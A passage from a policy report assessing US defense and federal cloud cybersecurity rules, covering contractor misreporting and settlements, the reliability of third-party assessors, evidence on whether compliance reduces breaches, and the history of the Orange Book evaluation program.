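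| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls and an uncorrected score | Yes |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Missing controls on a development system | Yes |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Missing controls on an Air Force contract | No |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | Missing controls and a false score | Yes |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $420,000 | Poor protection of technical drawings | Yes |
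| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Missing controls behind a score of 110 | No |
| Honeywell Aerospace | August 2026 | $2.04 million | Missing controls on two networks | Yes |

No court found any of these contractors liable. Aerojet Rocketdyne came closest, settling on the second day of trial. MORSECORP admitted facts. Honeywell Aerospace admitted no liability in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), and the government did not concede that its claims were weak. Companies often settle claims they think they could defeat, because a trial costs more and a loss would mean triple damages. A settlement is therefore better evidence that the government had a plausible case than that the company lied.

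Swiss Automation closely resembles the machine shop that reported a false score of 110. It makes precision parts, and the dispute concerned technical drawings, as Lollar explains in *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*.

### Do the lawsuits deter?

The payments are small compared with the contracts. If MORSECORP's contracts were worth at least $20 million, the lowest figure consistent with "tens of millions", it paid back no more than 23 percent of their value. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, has sales of about $80 billion a year, so $8.4 million is less than an hour of its revenue.

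The companies also paid less than triple the restitution. MORSECORP paid twice the restitution, and Honeywell paid about 2.1 times. Restitution of $2.3 million on contracts worth tens of millions suggests that in practice the government settles for an amount much closer to the value of the missing safeguards than to the whole contract price.

The chance of a case is low as well. Ancitus, a compliance vendor, counts nine False Claims Act cybersecurity cases in fiscal year 2025, with $52 million recovered. Some such cases concern other industries, but if all nine involved defense contractors, there would be one case a year for every 8,400 of the 76,000 companies that will need a third-party assessment. At those odds, a company that expected to pay what LOGZONE paid would face an average cost of about $60 a year. Even if the true risk were a hundred times higher, the cost would be about $6,000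 a year, compared with the $388,600 that the SBA estimates a small company would spend to comply and assess itself.

That calculation leaves out some of the consequences. A company under investigation pays its own lawyers and usually has to fix its network anyway. Honeywell also paid $350,000 toward the whistleblower's legal costs and may not charge the costs of the case to government contracts. The agreements still allow the government to bar a company from future contracts or prosecute individuals. Acquirers face risk too. Nightwing bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business in 2024 and then had to join the settlement over conduct that allegedly ended in 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Mayer Brown (2026) advises acquirers to check a target's exposure before they buy.

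Even so, the risk to an individual company depends mostly on whether someone inside it decides to sue. Whistleblowers started seven of the nine cases in the table, and they were typically people whose jobs showed them the gap between reported and actual compliance. Raytheon's was a former director of engineering, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). Aerojet Rocketdyne's was its former senior director of cybersecurity, who continued the case after the government declined to take it over and received $2.61 million. The prospect of that much money makes an employee with evidence a serious threat to a dishonest employer, while an owner who runs his own IT and tells nobody faces little risk.

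The lawsuits also work slowly. The Honeywell whistleblower sued in March 2022, but the alleged violations continued until the end of 2023, so the information was presumably no safer for those 21 months. The case settled in August 2026.

Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the Pentagon on supply chain security, told README that the act was "not a good tool" for enforcing these standards, partly because it pays people to accuse their employers. He is right that it makes honest companies nervous about signing anything. But before CMMC there was hardly any other check on contractors, and Penn State and MORSECORP might never have been checked without a whistleblower. A speaker on a panel with DIBCAC's director, quoted by PubKGroup, had the opposite worry, that self-reporting puts companies that spend money on security at a disadvantage to those that only say they do. That disadvantage is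 greater when enforcement is unlikely.

### How common is misreporting?

The lawsuits don't show how honestly contractors report their own compliance. They involve companies that had an informed, unhappy employee or that DIBCAC happened to assess, and miss those whose false scores nobody noticed. Courts usually keep whistleblower suits secret while the government investigates, so the public count also runs years behind. Nine settlements in about four years are consistent with a handful of dishonest companies or with thousands.

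The inspections cover more companies, but they measure compliance rather than whether companies reported it honestly. If three-quarters of contractors fail an assessment, some of them had honestly reported low scores, some had misread the requirements and some had lied. The surveys suggest that the first two groups are both large. An average reported score of 51 implies that many companies admit to gaps, and the drop in confidence suggests that many others doubt their own scores.

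The department can compare companies' own scores with the scores DIBCAC staff gave them, for every company DIBCAC has assessed since the scoring rule took effect. To estimate score inflation across the whole industry, DIBCAC would have to choose companies at random. A sample of 200 would give the share of contractors with seriously inflated scores to within about 7 percentage points, and DIBCAC had assessed 220 companies in three years by 2022.

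## How reliable are outside assessors?

Outside assessment is the obvious remedy when companies misjudge or misreport their own security. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits CMMC's assessors, has undergone both self-assessment and outside assessment because its contract with the Defense Department requires it to meet SP 800-171. In its August response to the department's request for comments, The Cyber AB (2026) admitted that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment it bought afterward and the official government assessment. It said this was because IT staff who report gaps to their bosses are reporting their own shortcomings.

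It also argued that the government could never build a large enough inspection force, and that private assessors are therefore the only workable check. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, though the Cyber AB depends on it for its existence. Private assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they check choose and pay them.

### Who approves the assessors

Under FedRAMP's older process, a private accreditor, A2LA, checks assessment firms against an international standard for inspection bodies, and FedRAMP decides whether to recognize them. FedRAMP can put a weak assessor on a corrective action plan and eventually remove it.

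The Defense Department gave the equivalent job for CMMC to the Cyber AB in November 2020 under a "no-cost" contract, under which the department pays nothing. The Cyber AB instead charges assessment firms for applying, for activation and for the right to do the work. It collects fees from the firms it oversees, which is a milder version of the assessors' own conflict of interest.

A CMMC assessment firm must meet 12 requirements. The Cyber AB checks ten of them, including the firm's finances, foreign ownership, insurance and staff. The department runs its own background check, and its assessment center, DIBCAC, tests the firm's network against SP 800-171. The firm fails if it misses a single requirement, while a defense contractor can get conditional status despite minor gaps. Lead assessors need five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

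| | FedRAMP (older process) | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessment firm | FedRAMP, after A2LA's accreditation | The Cyber AB, after the department's two checks |
| Who chooses and pays the firm | The cloud provider | The defense contractor |
| Who decides the outcome | An agency official, who reads the assessor's report | The assessment firm |

Schoemaker recommended that the government use private auditors for AI standards but keep the final approval for itself, as it does under FedRAMP.

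### What keeps an assessor honest

An assessor can usually please a client without lying, by accepting thin evidence on a disputed requirement or by ending its questions sooner. A firm known for this may win more business than a strict competitor.

Both programs bar assessors from evaluating work they advised on. Under the CMMC program rule, people cannot assess a company that they helped prepare within the past three years, and a cloud provider must hire different firms to advise it and to assess it. A firm that runs a practice assessment becomes a consultant if it explains how to close the gaps. According to Elevate's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, program officials specified in February 2026 what an assessment firm must leave out of a practice assessment to stay impartial.

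CMMC also requires a certified assessor who was not on the team to check the report, but that person answers to the same firm. Contractors can appeal, first to the assessment firm and then to the Cyber AB. Appeals correct only wrongful failures, because a company that passed too easily will not complain.

A second review by someone the client doesn't pay is the stronger safeguard. FedRAMP staff read each package, and in principle every agency that relies on it does too. Under CMMC, the assessment firm issues the certificate and uploads its results to a Defense Department database. Government staff may reassess a certified company and overrule the certificate, but the department doesn't routinely recheck a set share of certified companies.

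### The Inspector General's audit

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) tested whether the Cyber AB and the department had applied the 12 requirements. The auditors read the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The sample was not random, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for all 48.

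Ten of the requirements had been enforced for all 11 firms. The Cyber AB had fallen short on the other two:

- It had no signed agreement and code of conduct for two firms, and without those documents it could not enforce its right to expel them. Its chief executive said the documents might have disappeared when it changed computer systems in 2022.
- It had not confirmed that the quality reviewers at four firms were certified. The chief executive did not think the job needed technical skills, and the department had stated the requirement only orally.
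- It had not properly checked at any of the 11 that the required experts worked there. Where a firm said an expert was on staff, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format.

A former employee whose account was still open would have passed the email test.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidate firms. They agreed with nearly all of its decisions, but concluded that two of the three should have failed over the requirement to disable inactive accounts. One of those two had only two employees and had set no time limit for inactivity, but DIBCAC's assessors thought it met the intent of the rule. The lapse was probably harmless, but the disagreement shows that even assessors with no client to please can differ with auditors about what counts as meeting a requirement.

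The department partially agreed with the ten recommendations. When the report came out, the DoD Inspector General counted one as closed, four as open with acceptable plans and five as unresolved. The department promised to have every firm reauthorized before that firm began assessments under CMMC 2.0, and DIBCAC agreed to review a quarter of its recent assessments of these firms. But the department would not require the Cyber AB to check employment records, preferring to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which the Cyber AB did not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest.

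The audit covered how assessment firms entered the market, but it did not test whether authorized firms had judged contractors correctly, which matters more.

### How many assessors, and how many companies pass?

The number of assessors grew quickly in 2026. GAO reported 92 firms and 633 certified assessors for December 2025. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number of firms at 103 in May, and by mid-August the Cyber AB counted over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. CyberSheath's figure of 88 firms in June does not fit the others. About 2,000 contractors had certificates by August.

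How large the remaining demand is depends on whose estimate is right.

| Companies needing certification | Source | Companies per assessment firm | Share certified by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,000 | Defense Department's earlier estimate | About 690 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | Kirsten Davies | About 910 | 2.0% |
| 118,000 | CyberSheath | About 1,070 | 1.7% |

Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people could form about 370 teams. Even on the lowest estimate, each team would have to finish more than one assessment a week. The Cyber AB wants the minimum cut to two. It also wants to replace the government background investigation, which takes several months. FedRAMP does not require that investigation for assessors of low- and moderate-impact services.

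A shortage of assessors can make them less reliable, because overbooked assessors may rush, but it can also make them more reliable, because they have less to fear from losing a client. Since the July suspension of mandatory third-party assessments, more than 110 firms have been competing for contractors that volunteer or whose customers insist on a certificate, so they are probably more tempted to be lenient.

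The published counts do not give a pass rate. In a recap of the Cyber AB's January 2026 town hall, Summit 7 reported more than 800 certificates and about 100 other cases that had stalled, probably because of unfinished remediation plans or false starts. Roughly nine in ten of these cases got through, but the certificates include conditional ones, and the figures may omit companies that failed outright or withdrew.

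Even the 63 percent first-time pass rate in the survey that MeriTalk covered is higher than the rate in DIBCAC's own inspections, which most contractors failed. Companies that hire an assessor choose the date and usually prepare for months, so they should do better, but lenient assessors would also raise the pass rate. The department could distinguish between these explanations by reassessing a random sample of certified companies.

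### Microsoft's government cloud

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services built for sensitive government data. In March 2026, the investigative news organization ProPublica published an account of GCC High's FedRAMP review, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

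The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it, and began using it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted and decrypted as it moves between servers, because an intruder can read any data that travels unencrypted. Microsoft said drawing these for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where the encryption happened. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the reviewers never got the detail they wanted, even for email. They said Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

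Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to speak privately because it knew they might not criticize a paying client in writing. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and denies that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed. If the reviewer is right, the firms' official reports were more favorable to Microsoft than their private opinions.

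In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions, which would have forced Microsoft to start again. Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, turned to the Justice Department. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had authorized GCC High herself, took Microsoft's side. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.

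A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team could examine only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for further oversight and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

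The team's written reason was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies deploy GCC High during the review, and its public marketplace had advertised the service as "in process". In 2020, a refusal would have inconvenienced mainly the Justice Department. By 2024, other agencies had adopted the service, as had defense contractors, whose contracts require cloud services that meet FedRAMP's standards. Pentagon officials were calling to ask about the delay. Even the Cyber AB keeps its controlled information in GCC High. The longer Microsoft left the reviewers' questions unanswered, the more customers a refusal would have hurt and the stronger its bargaining position became.

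Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and met the conditions of the authorization, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it never received the 2024 team's criticisms. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP makes sure agencies have enough information to judge a service's risk but does not decide whether the service is secure enough. GCC High seems to have failed this more modest test too. The 2024 team wrote that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions."

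Much of ProPublica's account comes from reviewers who lost the argument, some of them anonymous, though the documents support its main points. ProPublica did not report that anyone had broken into GCC High through the undocumented parts. It had earlier found that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's security plan for the Justice Department did not mention these engineers, although Microsoft says it told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

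### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The Microsoft case cannot show how much the payment system distorts assessments in general. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

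Gujarat already required high-polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, which was less than it would usually cost to take and analyze the samples. The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

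- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Toward the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, which the auditors were not expecting. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

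The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

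### How far Gujarat carries over

The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's arrangement creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The Gujarat results are a good reason to doubt this, because qualified firms changed what they reported when the source and terms of their pay changed. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for third-party audits, but caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

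There is probably less misreporting under FedRAMP and CMMC than there was in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory look because it assumed they were unreliable, while FedRAMP's staff spent hundreds of hours on one. An American assessor also risks a False Claims Act suit. The Gujarat experiment would be harder to repeat with security assessors. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but two assessors may disagree in good faith about a network's security, as the Inspector General's auditors and DIBCAC did over inactive accounts. Assessors also need time to learn a complicated network, so the government might have to assign them for several years at a time.

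The researchers also did not test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own, but the researchers expected the changes to work best together. For example, an auditor who gets a flat fee and faces no rechecks could still take a side payment.

Rechecking is the part the Defense Department could adopt most easily, since it already has inspectors. At full scale, rechecking 20 percent of CMMC assessments would mean about 5,000 rechecks a year, roughly 70 times the rate at which DIBCAC inspected contractors up to 2022. The same share of the 2,000 certificates that existed in August would be 400 rechecks in total. A smaller random sample would still give assessors a reason to be careful, especially if the department published the results for each firm.

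Better-paid, randomly assigned assessors would not have changed much in the GCC High case. FedRAMP's reviewers already knew that evidence was missing, and they approved the service because too many customers depended on it. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to act on bad readings. In more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off.

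## Did the binding rules make systems more secure?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often hackers broke into federal suppliers that met the rules and those that did not. That comparison would be the equivalent of engineers' measurements of chimney emissions in Gujarat. The available evidence addresses three narrower questions, and it is strongest on the least important of them.

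| Question | Evidence on the US programs | Closest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did suppliers adopt the controls? | Inspections, audits and self-reported scores, with no baseline from before the rules | British surveys |
| Do the controls reduce intrusions? | One well-documented breach of an authorized service | Insurance claims and network studies |
| Did the purchasing rules cause either? | Individual companies that improved under legal pressure | Studies of US hospitals |

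The Defense Department collected no scores for adoption before 2020, so the average of 51 in CyberSheath's latest poll could follow years of progress or hardly any. Single companies are more informative. MORSECORP raised its score from -142 to 110 in less than two years, and probably would have moved more slowly without the contract clause behind the whistleblower's lawsuit. But MORSECORP was under investigation, which most suppliers never are, and its score does not measure break-ins.

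### Which controls reduce break-ins?

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 field studies that linked security measures to real incidents, such as insurance claims and infected machines. Companies did best when they exposed fewer systems to the internet, and fast patching came second. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organizations that hardened their systems (switching off or locking down what they did not need) were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. In a study by the cyber insurer Coalition, organizations running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make one. SP 800-171 requires suppliers to fix known flaws and scan for new ones, so it covers at least some of what seems to work.

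A study of Microsoft accounts found that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. But when Marsh studied whole organizations, it found that multifactor authentication had the weakest link to fewer claims of the 11 controls it tested. The results may differ because companies don't apply it to every user and system, or because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

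Woods and Seymour conclude from results like these that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The studies support the first claim well, but the second goes further than they do, because a mandate can also specify how quickly to patch or how widely to deploy a safeguard. The studies are also mostly correlational, and well-run companies do many things at once, so the effect of any one control is hard to isolate. For example, organizations with multifactor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69 percent against 81 percent), but multifactor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so other practices may explain the difference. Woods and Seymour both list an affiliation with Coalition, whose claims data their review uses.

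### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023, hackers began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, which federal agencies used under a FedRAMP authorization. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into more than 500 related personal accounts. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts. The board linked the hackers to the Chinese government.

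When someone logs in to a service like this, an identity system issues a digital token signed with a secret key, and the mail server trusts any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to replace them automatically and no alert for old ones. Because of a separate flaw, the mail service also accepted these tokens for business and government accounts. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

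State Department staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. They noticed unusual access to their mail systems on June 15, and the next day they received alerts from a rule they had written to monitor a log of who opened which mailbox. Only customers who paid for a premium license could see that log.

The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. It also faulted the government's rules, which "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". An honest and careful assessor could therefore have passed a service that still trusted a seven-year-old key. Google and Amazon went through the same FedRAMP process and had better protection against this kind of attack. The board traced such protections to lessons other providers drew from a 2009 Chinese campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, two years before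 FedRAMP existed.

The board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorizations, convene government experts for special reviews of the most important services, and require providers to give customers security logs at no extra cost. The last proposal illustrates what a purchasing rule could add, because an agency without the premium license could not have built State's alert. Nine months later, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High even though its reviewers lacked confidence in the system's security.

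### Gaps in the standards

Security rules other than the federal ones have gaps too. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could go wrong at an organization that followed a standard to the letter. It covered the tax agency's rules for protecting taxpayer data, the payment card industry's rules for merchants, and one of the rules for the North American electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, logged every passage that could leave a compliant organization insecure, and kept only the findings on which they all agreed.

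The researchers ended up with 148 problems. Some passages were ambiguous, some left out steps that a secure setup needs, some set unenforceable rules, and some would directly expose data. They then gave 49 of the problems to four people who worked with the standards.

| Expert verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Confirmed: the expert had seen the problem or its effects | 36 |
| Plausible: it could happen elsewhere | 10 |
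| Rejected | 3 |

The researchers favored the most serious problems when they chose the 49, so the 73 percent confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99. Four volunteers are also a small panel, though their confirmations carry more weight because their jobs depend on the standards, which gives them some reason to defend them. All four said they had met auditors who used the documents as line-by-line checklists, so reading the standards literally seems fair even though their writers often intended them as guidance.

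Stevens and colleagues did not examine SP 800-171 or FedRAMP, but their work makes it likely that these federal standards have similar gaps. They did not count breaches, so their work does not show how often attackers exploit such gaps. They also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, although one of their reports led to a change in the payment card rules. Some organizations add their own security measures where they think the compliance program falls short, as Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Above and Beyond*.

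### Hospitals that attested to security

The closest thing to a controlled test of a federal security condition comes from health care. The government offered payments to hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic health records and met "meaningful use" conditions, one of which concerned security. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide from the software vendor SOAPware, reproduces the version for doctors, who had to confirm that they had done a security risk analysis and corrected the deficiencies they found. Nobody outside had to verify the answer beforehand, much like a self-assessment under SP 800-171.

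*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, and compared how the number of data breaches changed in each group. This method controls for differences between the groups that stay constant over time, but not for other changes at the attesting hospitals, such as a new security chief.

The results were mixed. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue into the following year. Attestation had no detectable link to deliberate breaches by insiders, which are perhaps the hardest kind to prevent with a checklist. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. The early rise could mean that staff were struggling with new systems or that hospitals had started to notice mistakes they used to miss.

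Another study of the same program, *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, was less favorable. Hospitals that pursued meaningful use had no significant change in breaches overall, but their risk of an accidental breach was 1.771 times as high. The same researchers estimated that adopting electronic records tripled the risk of a breach. The program paid hospitals both to computerize their records and to protect them, so any benefit from the security condition had to offset the new risk. A security rule could well work better for a machine shop that already keeps Navy drawings on a server, because the shop would not be taking on that new risk.

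An older study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), may explain part of the disappointment. Its data from 243 hospitals suggested that compliance made no difference to actual security where hospitals already had mature security operations. The study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception, which may be inaccurate. Still, it makes sense that a baseline rule adds little at an organization that already does more than the rule requires, though many defense suppliers are well short of that.

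### Britain's basic certificate

Britain has come closer than the United States to measuring results. Its Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organization has five basic kinds of technical control, and the government requires the certificate for some contracts. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held one. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35 percent of holders, was that government contracts required it, so the purchasing rule clearly led some organizations to get certified. But holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, although the evaluators suspected overconfidence.

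The evaluation cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, put the figure at 92 percent. Insurance claims reflect real losses rather than opinions, but organizations that get certified may already be more careful, and neither figure comes with an adjustment for that.

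The ministry also relied on an estimate that the controls mitigate 99 percent of vulnerabilities that can be attacked from the internet. Woods and Seymour criticize a later, similar estimate of 98.5 percent. Its researchers assessed the controls on paper against 137 vulnerabilities in four imaginary companies, counted partial protection as success and assumed that the companies installed patches promptly. Real attackers also choose the vulnerabilities that suit them, and they exploit only about 5 percent of those known.

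### The breaches that did not happen

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was right to say in September 2026 that compliance does not equal security. The Exchange Online case and the work on standards both support her. But she gave no figures on how much the compliance rules had improved security, and they could have improved it a lot even if her remark is true. Harper reported that in the same speech she acknowledged assessors were asking how the department would now prove that its suppliers follow federal policy, and said the department still had to solve that problem.

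The best argument for the rules is that many suppliers lacked basic protection. One contractor in the 2019 audit had left 370 critical or high-severity flaws unfixed. Getting such a company to patch its servers should stop many less capable intruders, but it will not stop a foreign intelligence service with a stolen signing key. The British insurance data, though flawed, offer some support for this.

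The 2013 clause also required defense contractors to report break-ins, and the department set up an office to receive the reports. According to the DOD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*, that office, which is part of the center, also analyzes threats and shares warnings with contractors. One supplier's report can therefore protect other companies, and a test of whether compliant companies suffer fewer intrusions would miss that benefit.

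Defenders of the rules can also argue that one breach doesn't show how many attacks the rules stopped. FedRAMP covered about 300 services in early 2023, and a single intrusion does not establish a failure rate for them. But outsiders can't count prevented breaches, so the same argument could be made for rules that prevented none. The Exchange Online breach is more useful as evidence about the content of the rules, because it revealed a specific safeguard they should have required.

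### Who holds the missing data?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the yearly rates of serious intrusions at companies that passed an outside assessment, companies that assessed themselves and companies that did neither, adjusted for size and type of work. The Defense Department already has most of the data, because it holds contractors' scores and certification results, and contractors must send their incident reports to DC3. DFARS's *204.7302 Policy* requires contracting officers to consider a reported incident when they judge that contractor's compliance, so they already use both kinds of record for individual contractors. The department has published no comparison across contractors.

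The incident records are also flawed. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* found in 2022 that contractors' reports were often incomplete or late. The teams that monitor contractors' connections to the department's network did not pass the incidents they found to DC3. DC3 must compile a yearly report of all known thefts of data, but it posts the report on a classified network, so outside researchers cannot use it. In 2021, GAO recommended that the department develop outcome-based performance measures for CMMC. By March 2026, GAO counted that recommendation as implemented, four months before the department suspended the program's next phase.

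Even with complete records, a simple comparison of reported intrusions could mislead. A company without activity logs may never notice an intruder and so report nothing, while a company that has just met SP 800-171 starts finding problems. Analysts could reduce this bias by counting only intrusions discovered by outsiders, such as the FBI or an intelligence agency.

There may be enough certified companies to detect a large effect. Suppose that 1 percent of comparable uncertified companies suffer a serious intrusion each year. If certification made no difference, about 20 of the roughly 2,000 companies that held CMMC certificates in August 2026 would suffer one. Chance alone would bring that number down to 10 or fewer only about one time in 100, but to 15 or fewer about one time in six. One year of data could therefore show that certification halves the risk, but not that it cuts the risk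 by a quarter.

Certified companies also sought certification voluntarily or because customers insisted, so they may differ from other companies in ways that no adjustment captures. If the department brings back third-party assessment for a smaller set of contracts, it could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of a group of similar contracts require an outside assessor first, then comparing intrusions at the two groups of suppliers.

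## Which similar rules were dropped, waived or never made binding?

FedRAMP and SP 800-171 both became binding, so a forecast based on them alone would overstate how often voluntary frameworks do. In the 1980s, the Defense Department tried to change how computer makers built their products, and the results disappointed the people who had planned the effort. OMB required security statements from software companies in 2022 and dropped the requirement in 2026. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has been compulsory for federal agencies since 2017 but has never become a general condition of selling to them.

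### The Orange Book

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted computers that could hold classified files while people without clearance used the same machine. The government paid contractors to develop such systems, with limited success. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the Defense Department changed its approach in the late 1970s. It planned to publish security criteria and have its own evaluators rate commercial products against them.

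The Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in August 1983. The ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In class C, users decided who could read their files. From B1 up, the system itself labeled information by classification and stopped programs from copying it to places where less-cleared users could read it. A1 also required formal verification of the design. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, did the evaluations.

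The center expected vendors to earn a C2 rating with their existing products, then move up to B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and finally build the B2-to-A1 systems the military needed.

Evaluations went badly from the start. An early draft had used IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 candidate, but in 1984 RACF earned only C1. According to discussions at the time, it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the system too much. Other disputes arose because the evaluators had not written the criteria. They argued with vendors about which parts of a system counted as "named objects" that needed access controls. They also demanded far more design documents for C2 and B1 products than the book listed, and vendors hired staff to write documents that their own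 programmers never used. An online forum for these questions had collected more than 2,500 entries by 2000.

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, about five a year, and some were repeat evaluations of newer versions of the same product. Only 15 were at B2 or above.

### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s, the center had lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, issued by the interagency security committee NTISSC on July 15, 1987, gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring systems up to C2 if they held classified or sensitive unclassified information and not every user was allowed to see everything on them. These systems had to identify each user, keep audit records, control access and clear leftover data.

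Agencies had two easy ways around the policy. The policy required C2-level protection but did not mention the center's ratings, so an agency could decide for itself that an unrated system was good enough. An agency could also grant itself a written exception if the upgrade would cost too much, was technically unsound or would delay its work. It did not have to report exceptions to anyone outside the agency, so there is no reliable way to tell how many agencies used them.

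Lipner thinks the policy worked more or less by default. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so agencies would have had trouble buying an unevaluated one. But many of the ratings came late. Evaluators had completed 30 evaluations of all classes by the end of 1992, the deadline year, and another 46 over the next six years.

### Why vendors avoided the higher classes

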